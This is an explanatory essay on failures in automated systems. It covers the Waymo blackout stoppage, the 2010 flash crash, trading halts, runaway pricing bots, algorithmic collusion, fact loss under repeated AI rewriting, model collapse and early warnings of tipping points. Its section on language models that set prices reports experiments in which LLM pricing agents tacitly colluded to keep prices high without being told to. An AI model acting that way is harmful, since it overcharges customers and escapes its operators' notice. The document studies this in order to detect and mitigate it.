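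E-mini prices fell by more than 5 per cent between 2.41 and 2.45 p.m. Standing offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds because the next sales would have pushed the price down too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

A second crisis hit individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too fast. As these firms withdrew, the only prices left for some orders were placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Some shares in large companies traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to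 sensible levels.

The timing suggests that the five-second pause caused the recovery, and the regulators' staff thought it gave buyers a chance to come back. Five seconds is too short for most people to make a decision, so the buyers who returned first were probably machines. But we can't tell from a single episode what the price would have done without the pause.

### The dispute over the cause

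*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. It classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded in much the same way when prices collapsed as on the earlier days, and they rarely held more than a few thousand contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile by their response to the selling. The same trading rules that did no harm in an ordinary market became harmful when the market was thin.

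CME Group rejected the emphasis on one order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the fund sold more than half of them while the price was rising again. The regulators' figures support the second point, since the program had sold about 35,000 by the time of the pause. Nanex, a company that analyses market data, examined the fund's trades and argued that the program sold gently and waited for buyers when prices dropped sharply, which would mean that the fast traders did the damage.

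In 2015 American prosecutors charged a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London. They accused him of spoofing, which meant placing large sell orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016. It is less clear that he helped cause the crash, because shortly before the steepest part of the fall he had switched off the program that placed most of these orders. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) rebuilt the record of buy and sell orders and found it highly unlikely that his orders were the cause. They thought the data were consistent with the regulators' explanation of a large, badly executed sale in an already strained market.

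That explanation seems the best supported of the three, though the sale alone wasn't enough to cause the crash. The fund had sold as much before without a crash, the fast traders behaved as usual, and the market had been nervous all day. The combination caused the crash, which is why people looking for a single cause keep naming different ones.

### Why people noticed at once

Nobody needed an inquiry to learn that something had gone wrong on either day. Four conditions made the failures visible and allowed someone to act:

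| Condition | San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | E-mini market, 6 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| An abrupt departure from a known baseline | Cars that normally keep moving stood in junctions with their hazard lights on | The price fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes |
| Loss in one place | The streets of the blackout area | One contract on one exchange, before the trouble reached shares |
| An identifiable operator | Waymo | CME Group |
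| A means of stopping | Waymo could suspend the service | The exchange could pause trading |

Both failures were visible at once, but measuring them precisely took longer. People in San Francisco could see stalled cars that evening, but the public did not learn the number of stops for almost six weeks. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their account of the 2010 crash, and researchers were still arguing over it years later.

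The last two conditions also matter more than they may seem to. San Francisco's government has no power to regulate Waymo, so the city depended on reaching someone at the company. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to messages described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 8.24 p.m. she wrote that all the cars had pulled over or were on their way back. If the cars had belonged to thirty small companies, Lurie would have had to contact all of them. In the 2010 crash, CME's pause covered only its own exchange, and the worst trades in individual shares came after the pause.

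The welfare scenario described by Darius and colleagues meets none of the four conditions. Claims fall a little at a time, the losses are spread over many households, each department runs only its own agent, and nobody can shut down the whole arrangement.

### What had grown before the failure

Both failures were sudden, but the weakness behind each was older. The confirmation rule dated from the fleet's early days. In its blog post, Waymo wrote that the rule had worked in smaller outages and that the company was now adapting it to the fleet's current scale.

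Such a weakness can grow without showing up in the daily figures. In another example with invented numbers, each car asks for help once every 100 minutes on a normal day and once every 10 minutes in a blackout, and the staff can answer 70 requests a minute.

| Cars in the fleet | Requests a minute on a normal day | Requests a minute in a city-wide blackout | Spare capacity in a blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
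| 200 | 2 | 20 | 50 |
| 700 | 7 | 70 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | −30 |

Even the largest fleet uses only a seventh of the staff's capacity on a normal day. A small outage that affects a tenth of its cars produces 19 requests a minute, which the staff answer easily. Managers who judged the rule by experience would have good reason to keep it, and each small outage would add to their confidence. They would see the problem only in a large outage, which is the event they need to avoid.

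It is unclear how closely this matches Waymo's history. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio means little without the number of requests per car on normal days and in emergencies. Waymo's own explanation makes a slow loss of margin likely, but the company has not published figures over time that would show when the margin ran out.

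Part of the weakness in the futures market grew over a single day. Offers to buy E-mini contracts near the current price had dropped from about $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2.30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began to sell. Another part developed over years, as fast traders came to account for a large share of trades. A rule that ties sales to volume is sensible as long as heavy trading means that many people want to buy. With more fast trading, volume became a poorer guide to the number of buyers who would hold their contracts, and a seller could keep using the same rule without noticing the change. The regulators' staff also concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large order.

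Every trade was recorded, but experts still disagree about whether the data showed a warning before the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"*, reported that their measure of one-sided trading had reached extreme levels before prices collapsed. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the measure and found that it peaked afterwards. The measure depends so much on how people compute it that it would have been hard to act on that afternoon.

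### What trading halts can do

Exchanges have long used automatic halts, and Hammond and colleagues recommend studying financial market regulation for lessons about AI agents. After the crash of October 1987, American exchanges adopted rules for halting the whole market. The 2010 fall was too small to trigger them, so regulators later added a halt for individual shares. Under the current system, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent.

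A halt gives people time to find out whether a falling price reflects bad news or only a temporary shortage of buyers. Buyers can return after a shortage, as they did in 2010, but if the news is bad, the price will keep falling after the halt. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, market-wide halts stopped trading on four days, and share prices still fell until March 23. The halts may have made trading more orderly on those days, but investors still had a reason to sell.

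The new rules were severely tested on the morning of 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after falls in China. In *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. More than four-fifths of the halts were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. Some of these funds sold for much less than the shares they held were worth. Traders normally close such a gap by buying the fund and selling the shares, but that is risky when trading in either may halt at any moment. A halted share also has no current price from which to value the fund. Each halt followed a sensible rule for a single security, but so many halts together probably helped to keep prices wrong. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

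China had a worse experience in January 2016 with a new rule that paused the market after a fall of 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. The two limits were so close that anyone who wanted to sell had reason to hurry once the market reached the first. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and the regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. So a halt can speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt, depending largely on the thresholds and on how trading restarts.

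Even a well-designed halt responds to speed. A share that loses 1 per cent every five minutes is never far from its average price over the previous five minutes, so the 5 per cent band moves down with it and no halt occurs. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, the share loses 54 per cent. The market-wide rule measures falls from the previous day's close, so it would catch such a fall in the whole index within the first hour. But that baseline resets each day, so an index that lost 1 per cent a day would be down 63 per cent after 100 trading days without triggering a halt.

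A fixed baseline would catch both of these examples, because a price is easy to measure and yesterday's price is a fair standard for today's. A five-minute halt also causes little disruption when people expect trade to resume much as before. Neither advantage usually applies to slow-building harm. After several years of gradual change, people may no longer agree on what was normal. A pause of five minutes or even a day would give them more time, which they have already had plenty of, and would leave the cause in place.

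Waymo's new alert also detects sudden failure but not a gradual loss of spare capacity. When requests about dead traffic signals suddenly rise, the company will now learn within minutes that a queue is forming, which could have saved much of the hour it lost in December. On ordinary days the alert will not go off, however large the fleet becomes. To detect the loss of spare capacity, someone has to estimate, each time the company adds cars, how many requests a city-wide emergency would produce, and compare that with how many the staff can answer. Before the San Francisco blackout, Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants.

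## Harms that build up slowly: compounding prices, pricing algorithms and degrading information

Gradual change can become very large before anyone stops it. In April 2011, the price of a biology textbook on Amazon reached $23,698,655.93 after rising by the same percentage each day. Two sellers' programs set the prices, and both were following their rules.

### A textbook for 24 million dollars

The book was Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how a member of his biology laboratory went to buy a spare copy and found two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept watching the page and found that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

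The two rules form a feedback loop in which each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. From an assumed starting price of $100, the price takes ln(237,000)/ln(1.268), or about 52, rounds to reach $23.7 million, which is seven and a half weeks at one round a day. Each round raises the price by 27 per cent, which adds $27 in the first round and about $5 million in the last. The $100 is plausible because profnath's price fell to $106.23 the day after the peak and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. On that assumption, about 42 rounds had passed by the time Eisen's colleague looked.

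Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small amount. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed to charge more than profnath did. Each rule also works well against a rival whose price is fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath's program sets its price at $99.83, bordeebook's sets its price at $127.06, and neither changes it again. Prices spiralled because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1, and neither seller could see that product from its own rule alone. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any mark-up by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would have made prices rise indefinitely.

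Like a trading halt, a limit on sudden changes could have missed all this. A block on rises of more than 30 per cent a day, for example, would have allowed all 52 steps. A fixed ceiling of $500 in either program would have stopped both within eight rounds.

The episode did little harm, since used copies were available from $35.54 and nobody is known to have paid the higher prices. It also ended easily, because anyone who looked at a price in the millions could see it was absurd. Customers are less protected when prices rise slowly to a level that still seems ordinary.

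### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion means keeping prices above the competitive level without an agreement or any communication. Competition authorities have been fairly lenient about it, partly because it is hard for people to do. It may be easier for software. The booksellers' programs followed fixed multipliers, but newer pricing programs experiment and learn from the results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let such programs set prices in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. The programs had no instruction to collude and no way of sending messages.

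In the basic set-up, two firms sell similar products and choose one of 15 prices in each round. Each firm's program remembers only the two prices of the previous round, so it can face 225 situations. It keeps a table with an entry for every price in every situation, 3,375 in all. An entry Q is the program's estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates the entry it has just used:

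new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. At first the programs pick prices at random. As the rounds go by, they experiment less and choose the price with the highest entry more often.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome on a scale where 0 is the profit firms earn under ordinary competition and 1 is the profit they would earn as a monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, the programs' profits ended between 0.7 and 0.9.

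The updating rule explains how two programs can separately arrive at high prices. Suppose one has learned to answer low prices with low prices. If the other cuts its price, it earns more for one round and less for several rounds afterwards. The updates lower its score for cutting to reflect those later rounds, until keeping the price high scores better. If the same happens with the first program, neither gains by undercutting.

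Calvano and colleagues tested this by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single round. The other then cut its price too. In one common case, where both had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that no program could respond to a rival's cut, prices stayed close to the competitive level. These results are good evidence that the threat of a price war was keeping prices high.

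Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.64 with three firms and to 0.56 with four. It also dropped below 0.6 when one firm kept entering and leaving the market at random.

### Objections about time and realism

At the midpoint of the settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years at one round every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues argue that profits start to rise long before that, and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. They tested a version of the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The score fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what a program had learned was useful only against its old partner. The score then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which suggests that training beforehand would shorten the learning period but not eliminate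 it.

The market was also much simpler than a real one. Calvano and colleagues varied costs, demand and the number of firms, but only one at a time. They left out lasting changes in a single firm's costs. Such changes would make it hard for a rival to tell whether a price cut was an attempt to undercut it or a response to cheaper supplies. In most runs both firms used the same kind of program, which may make coordination easier.

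Other economists doubt that such results always show collusion. Programs that learn badly can also end up with high prices, and a better program could then profit by undercutting them. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that the design of the learning program strongly affects how far prices rise. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from how programs explore, and that programs which explore at random do learn to collude. Their price-cut test supports this for their own programs, for which a cut was almost never profitable. The test can't show which kind of program firms use, and firms rarely disclose it.

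### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations have had to report every price change to a public database since 2013. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, but it also lets pricing software track every competitor's prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these data to study margins, the difference between what a station charges and the wholesale price.

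No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met the test, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary with the same title, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

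Adopters might have earned more anyway, for example because better managers are quicker to buy new software. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that head office was promoting the software, a decision unlikely to have depended on conditions at one station.

Clark and Ershov report that adopting pricing software raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. Assad and colleagues report that margins rose only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. Better demand forecasting alone is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations with no competitors and stations whose neighbours hadn't adopted.

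The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used three signs instead of four, classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and found an average rise of 9 per cent. In two-station markets where both were adopters, it found a rise of 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre.

The draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. An official who checked after six months would have concluded that the software was harmless. The researchers think the delay was the time the programs took to learn. This fits how stations behaved in markets with two stations where both had adopted. Each became more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a rise.

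A year is still short compared with the simulations. A station that changed its price ten times a day (an invented figure) would make 3,650 changes in a year, while Calvano's programs needed 850,000 rounds. If the delay was the time the commercial software took to learn, that software must learn far more efficiently than Calvano's programs. This is possible because developers say it trains on past data before it goes into use. But the delay could also have another cause, such as station owners gradually trusting the software with more decisions, and Clark and Ershov's later summary doesn't mention it.

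Higher margins could have other explanations. Economic models show that prices can rise without collusion when firms compete through pricing algorithms. Several stations may also have bought the same product, and the supplier's software could then coordinate their prices centrally. The data don't show who used which software, and the researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any supplier or brand. The study provides strong evidence that the software softened competition, but weaker evidence that the programs learned to collude on their own.

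For a driver, 3.2 cents a litre adds €1.60 to the price of a 50-litre tank. Few people would notice that when prices change from hour to hour, and nobody would sue over it. Clark and Ershov point out that firms in most countries can also legally adopt the software separately, because competition law mainly targets communication between firms. One remedy they discuss is to test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and to flag any that punish rivals for cutting prices. This is feasible for software because an examiner can run a program thousands of times. The test would need to run several programs together for long enough to avoid repeating the six-month check's mistake.

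### Language models that set prices

Firms can now use language models to set prices, which weakens the objection that pricing algorithms take too long to learn. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about competition and price wars, so it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of trials to learn how they work.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language-model agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents raised or lowered their prices after a competitor did the same. They also wrote out their reasoning, so Fish and colleagues could run a test that isn't possible with petrol stations. They inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning, reran the market from that point and got significantly higher prices. The worries therefore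 seem to have influenced the agent's pricing decision.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions also changed prices substantially, which makes the outcome hard to predict but suggests a simple remedy. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid tacit collusion, with no explanation of how, lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05. That was close to cost and below the price that ordinary competition between slightly different products would produce.

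The same study found that pairs of similar agents kept prices high when both valued future profits, and that differences between agents usually weakened this collusion. Model size was an exception. A larger model paired with a smaller one could collude more successfully, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. A regulator who hoped to protect customers by requiring firms to use different models would therefore need to know which differences reduce collusion.

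An instruction that works in these simulated markets may not work alongside a long list of commercial goals. The firm that writes the instructions profits from the high prices, so it has little reason to add a sentence that lowers them. It may not even know that its agent is colluding.

### Facts lost in rewriting

Price changes leave a series of numbers that someone can compare later, but text can become less accurate without leaving any such record, especially when programs rewrite other programs' output.

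Hammond and colleagues measured this with 100 news articles from BuzzFeed. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote ten factual questions about each article. The older GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the original questions from the new text. It got about 96 per cent right at the start and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

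If the loss was steady, each rewrite removed about 6 per cent of the remaining facts. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one would see only small losses and be misled like the factory manager, even though the eighth version had lost more than a third of the facts tested. If all eight writers had worked from the original article instead, the losses would not have accumulated, and each version would have lost about 6 per cent.

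The test overstates the danger in some ways. A humorous version for teenagers is supposed to leave details out, and the scores don't distinguish missing facts from false ones, which do more damage. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and newer models would probably lose less at each step. But smaller losses still compound. If each rewrite lost 1 per cent, the text would reach the same level after about 47 rewrites instead of eight.

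Some errors are also biased in one direction. Hammond and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which passing texts along a chain of AI systems reinforced gender stereotypes. Consulting several sources would not cancel out such correlated errors.

### Models trained on other models' output

Language models write a growing share of the text available for training new ones. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human writing, trained the next model on the first one's output, and repeated the process. The output grew steadily worse, a decline they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits.

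Rare material disappears first, even if every generation copies as faithfully as it can. In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, one document covers an obscure topic. Each generation draws 1,000 documents at random from the previous collection, with repeats allowed. The topic has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of being left out of the first draw, and once it is gone it can't come back. After ten generations, the chance that it has vanished is about 84 per cent.

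If the collection began with 100 such topics, around 16 would be left after ten generations. Those topics would have grown to an average of about six documents each, so rare topics as a group would still fill about a tenth of the collection. Someone who monitored only that total would see almost no change while most of the topics disappeared.

Shumailov's result depends heavily on throwing away the old data. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in the training set at every step, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took this further in 2024 by adding each generation's output to everything that had come before, instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, replacing the data makes the error after *n* generations *n* times the original error. If the data accumulate, the error is at most the original multiplied by

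1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is ten times as large in the first case and at most 1.55 times as large in the second. In their experiments, small language models and models that generate images and molecules also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

Accumulation is closer to what happens in practice, since old web data remains available when companies train new models, but it makes the training set grow with every generation. Kazdan and colleagues studied a compromise where old and new data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Quality then declined slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result in a mathematical model, where even a small fixed share of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from improving performance. Developers also select and filter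 the model-written text they use, which the simplest versions of these experiments leave out.

Models trained on AI-written text could plausibly lose uncommon knowledge gradually, so Darius and colleagues are right to list this decline among the risks that appear only after a long time. The experiments suggest, however, that the decline depends on which data developers keep, rather than following automatically when models learn from one another. The early forecast that AI-written text would inevitably ruin later models now looks wrong, because it assumed that fresh human data would vanish.

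### Fast and slow cases compared

The slow cases differ from the robotaxi stoppage and the 2010 crash in several ways at the same time:

| Case | Size of each step | Who bears the loss | Baseline | Responsible party | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, San Francisco, 2025 | A car stops in a junction | People in one part of a city | Traffic that normally moves | Waymo | Suspend the service |
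| E-mini crash, 2010 | A fall of over 5 per cent in minutes | Traders in one market, then in shares | The price minutes before | CME Group | Pause trading |
| Textbook prices, 2011 | 27 per cent a day | Almost nobody | An ordinary price for the book, which neither program checked | Two sellers, each following its own rule | A ceiling in either program |
| German petrol | Part of a rise of about 3 cents a litre | Every driver, a little at a time | Similar markets without the software | Station owners and software suppliers, with no known agreement | No single switch |
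| Repeated rewriting | About 6 per cent of the remaining facts | Readers of the later versions | The original article | Each rewriter, for one step | Go back to the original |
| Training on model output | A few rare topics in each generation | People who need uncommon knowledge | Human-written data, if someone kept it | Many developers and publishers | Keep original data in the training set |

The textbook case is only partly like the other slow cases, because the price rose by a large amount each day and either seller could have stopped the spiral in a minute. It lasted for weeks because nobody was checking the prices, until one curious customer noticed. The harm at the petrol stations was harder to detect. Even a driver who suspected that fuel was overpriced could not have told how much of the price was due to software, because wholesale costs and demand were changing too.

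The researchers could answer that question because they could compare the stations that had adopted the software with the many that had not. If every station had adopted it in the same month, they could still have compared margins before and after, but they would have struggled to separate the software's effect from everything else that changed. As slow harm spreads, it can leave fewer unaffected cases to use as a baseline. Text written before language models became common is also a limited baseline, because nobody can produce more of it.

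## How slow change ends in sudden collapse, and what warning it gives

Someone with a baseline for comparison can detect overpriced petrol or garbled articles while the harm is still growing. Other systems look almost unchanged while they lose the ability to recover from disturbances, then collapse suddenly. Granovetter's bell-curve crowds behaved like this. A short equation shows how such a collapse happens, why it is hard to reverse and what someone could measure beforehand.

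### A resting state that disappears

Imagine a lake that can be either clear or cloudy with algae. Its state changes according to

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the lake's cloudiness, measured from a middling level, so a clear lake has a negative value. The slowly changing condition r is the amount of fertiliser washing in, also measured from a reference level. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real lake.

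The lake stops changing wherever dx/dt is zero, which happens at x = −1, 0 and 1 when r is 0. The states at −1 (clear) and 1 (cloudy) are stable, so the lake returns to them after a small push. The state at 0 is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, and the slightest push sends the lake toward clear or cloudy. A clear lake therefore recovers from any disturbance that doesn't carry it past the border at 0.

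Now let r rise slowly, so that the lake has time to settle at each step.

| Condition r | Clear state x | Push needed to cross the border | Recovery rate 3x² − 1 | Variance, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.171 | −0.9 | 0.72 | 1.43 | 1.4 |
| 0.288 | −0.8 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 2.2 |
| 0.357 | −0.7 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| 0.384 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 25 |

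At r = 0.357 the condition is 93 per cent of the way to the tipping point, but the lake has moved only from −1 to −0.7. At about 0.385 the clear state meets the border and both disappear, which mathematicians call a fold bifurcation. Only the cloudy resting state is left, at about 1.15, and the lake moves there.

Extending the trend in x as a straight line from r = 0.357 gives a further rise of about 0.02 by r = 0.385. The actual rise is 0.12, followed by a jump of 1.73. The third column of the table shows the danger much better than x does, because the push needed to tip the lake has shrunk by three-quarters while the water still looks fairly clear. In practice, a storm or heatwave would probably tip the lake before r reached 0.385.

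### Why it is hard to go back

If the lake's managers respond to the collapse by cutting r back to 0.357, where the lake was recently clear, it stays cloudy. Even at r = 0 it settles at 1 instead of −1. The cloudy state disappears only when r falls below −0.385, so the managers must cut r by twice as much as it had risen since the start. If they can't cut it that far, the collapse is permanent.

This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The factory with the overloaded cooling plant doesn't have it, because switching off a few machines brings the load back under 100, which the cooling can handle. Shallow lakes are a standard example of hysteresis. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, explain that these lakes can be either clear and full of plants or murky with algae under identical conditions, because each state has feedback that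 maintains it. They add that reversing such a shift typically requires bringing the condition back well past the level at which the shift began.

### Why recovery slows before the collapse

The equation also suggests a warning sign. Let y be a small displacement from the clear state, caused by a storm, for example. Putting x + y into the equation in place of x, and ignoring the terms in y² and y³ because they are tiny, leaves

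dy/dt = −(3x² − 1)y

The displacement therefore shrinks at the rate λ = 3x² − 1, and after a time t only a fraction e^(−λt) of it remains. As r rises from 0 to 0.357, λ falls from 2 to 0.47, and the time for nine-tenths of a disturbance to fade grows from 1.2 units to 4.9. This slowing of recovery is called critical slowing down. At the tipping point λ is zero, and a small disturbance no longer fades exponentially.

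In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, brought together the theory and evidence for using it as an alarm. The most direct method is to give the system a small push and time its recovery. That is impractical for most natural systems, but nature supplies pushes of its own, and slower recovery changes the pattern they leave. Suppose a random shock of typical size σ arrives at regular intervals Δt. Then

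next y = a × (current y) + new shock, where a = e^(−λΔt)

and the long-run variance of y is σ²/(1 − a²). Two measurable quantities rise as λ falls:

- Autocorrelation is the correlation between one reading and the next, which here equals a. For readings one time unit apart, it rises from 0.14 at r = 0 to 0.63 at r = 0.357. Each reading looks more like the last because less of the old disturbance has faded.
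- Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the shocks are small and frequent, it is proportional to 1/λ and rises about fourfold over the same stretch, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have gone.

Most of this rise comes late. When r is halfway to the tipping point, the variance is only about 50 per cent above its starting value. Variance can also rise when the lake is no closer to collapse. A stormy year that doubled the size of every shock would quadruple the variance but leave the autocorrelation unchanged, which is a reason to measure both.

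Scheffer and colleagues cited a study that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, and another that found rising variance in the brain's electrical signals minutes before an epileptic seizure. They also acknowledged the method's limits. A rare extreme event can tip a system that was never drifting towards a threshold, without any warning signal. The signals can also appear before a milder change that has no hysteresis. In financial markets, traders profit from any pattern that predicts prices, and their trading tends to destroy it.

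### Identical grains and unequal avalanches

In the lake equation, collapse comes at a particular value of r, and a monitor can in principle detect the approach to that value. The sandpile model, which Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld published in 1987, has no such approach to detect once the pile has built up.

The model is a grid of squares. Grains of sand fall one at a time onto randomly chosen squares. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple as well. Grains that pass over the edge are lost.

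A three-by-three grid has three grains of sand on each square. One more grain on the middle square makes it topple, then its neighbours, then the corners. After ten topplings the sand is still, and 12 of the 28 grains have fallen off the grid. The middle square is now empty, so the next grain to land there moves nothing. The two grains were identical and landed on the same square, but their effects differed because the arrangement of the sand had changed.

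On a large grid, the pile grows to an average of slightly more than two grains per square and stays near that level. Avalanches then come in all sizes, with many small ones, a few enormous ones and no typical size. Physicists call this self-organised criticality because the pile gets there without anyone adjusting it. Knowing what set off an avalanche, or the average height of the pile, helps little in predicting the avalanche's size. A full map of the grid would make the size predictable, but few real systems can be mapped that completely.

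Power grids resemble the sandpile in that a failed line shifts its load to other lines, which may then fail too. In 2004 Carreras, Newman and colleagues examined North American blackouts and found that very large ones were far more common than they would be if frequency fell exponentially with size. They proposed that growing demand pushes a grid towards its limit, while repairs and upgrades after each blackout pull it back, so the grid stays near its limit much as the sandpile does.

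The data fit this account but don't establish it. Storms also vary enormously in size, and some blackouts may be large because the storm was. Designing a network to withstand common faults can also leave it exposed to rare, very large ones. The spread of blackout sizes doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the record contains few of the largest blackouts, which matter most to the argument. The evidence that huge blackouts are likely enough to plan for is stronger than the evidence that grids work like the sandpile.

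### An experiment on a whole lake

Ecologists can deliberately push a lake towards a new state and watch for slowing down, whereas they can't rerun ancient climates. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011, *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*) did this over three summers in Peter Lake, a six-acre lake in northern Wisconsin (UW–Madison, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*).

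Small fish dominated Peter Lake and ate the tiny animals that graze on algae. Researchers added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, and expected the whole food chain to rearrange itself. The lake already had 39 adult bass, and the researchers added 12 in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,280 young ones. The control was nearby Paul Lake, an unaltered lake with the same weather where adult bass were already dominant.

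The researchers tracked chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, with daily samples and floating sensors that took a reading every five minutes. For most of July 2009, the recovery rate in Peter Lake was close to zero and the autocorrelation was close to one. Both signs were present again in 2010 until late July. The variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far above Paul Lake's. By about mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of algae.

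As Carpenter and colleagues concluded, the warnings came more than a year before the transition was complete. But a manager would care more about the time left before the change became unstoppable, which the experiment wasn't designed to measure. The clear slowing of July 2009 came almost a year after the first bass were added, though one other measure, the share of the variance in slow fluctuations, had already risen in late 2008. Nobody tried to stop the shift once the signals appeared, so nobody knows whether removing the bass in August 2009 would have worked.

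The researchers also tested the method under very favourable conditions, as they acknowledge. They knew which change was coming, drove it slowly, measured the right quantity very often and had an undisturbed lake for comparison. The result is strong evidence that the signals occur in at least one real ecosystem, but much weaker evidence that someone could recognise them with only one lake, a monthly sample and no idea what was about to happen.

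### Warnings that come too late

Two years earlier, in *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) had already considered whether a warning leaves time to act. They used a computer model of a lake fishery that could tip from a state dominated by large predatory fish to one dominated by the small fish they eat. Either angling or building along the shore could cause the shift. Authorities can restrict angling quickly, but shoreline building removes the fallen trees where young predators hide, and people can reverse that loss only gradually.

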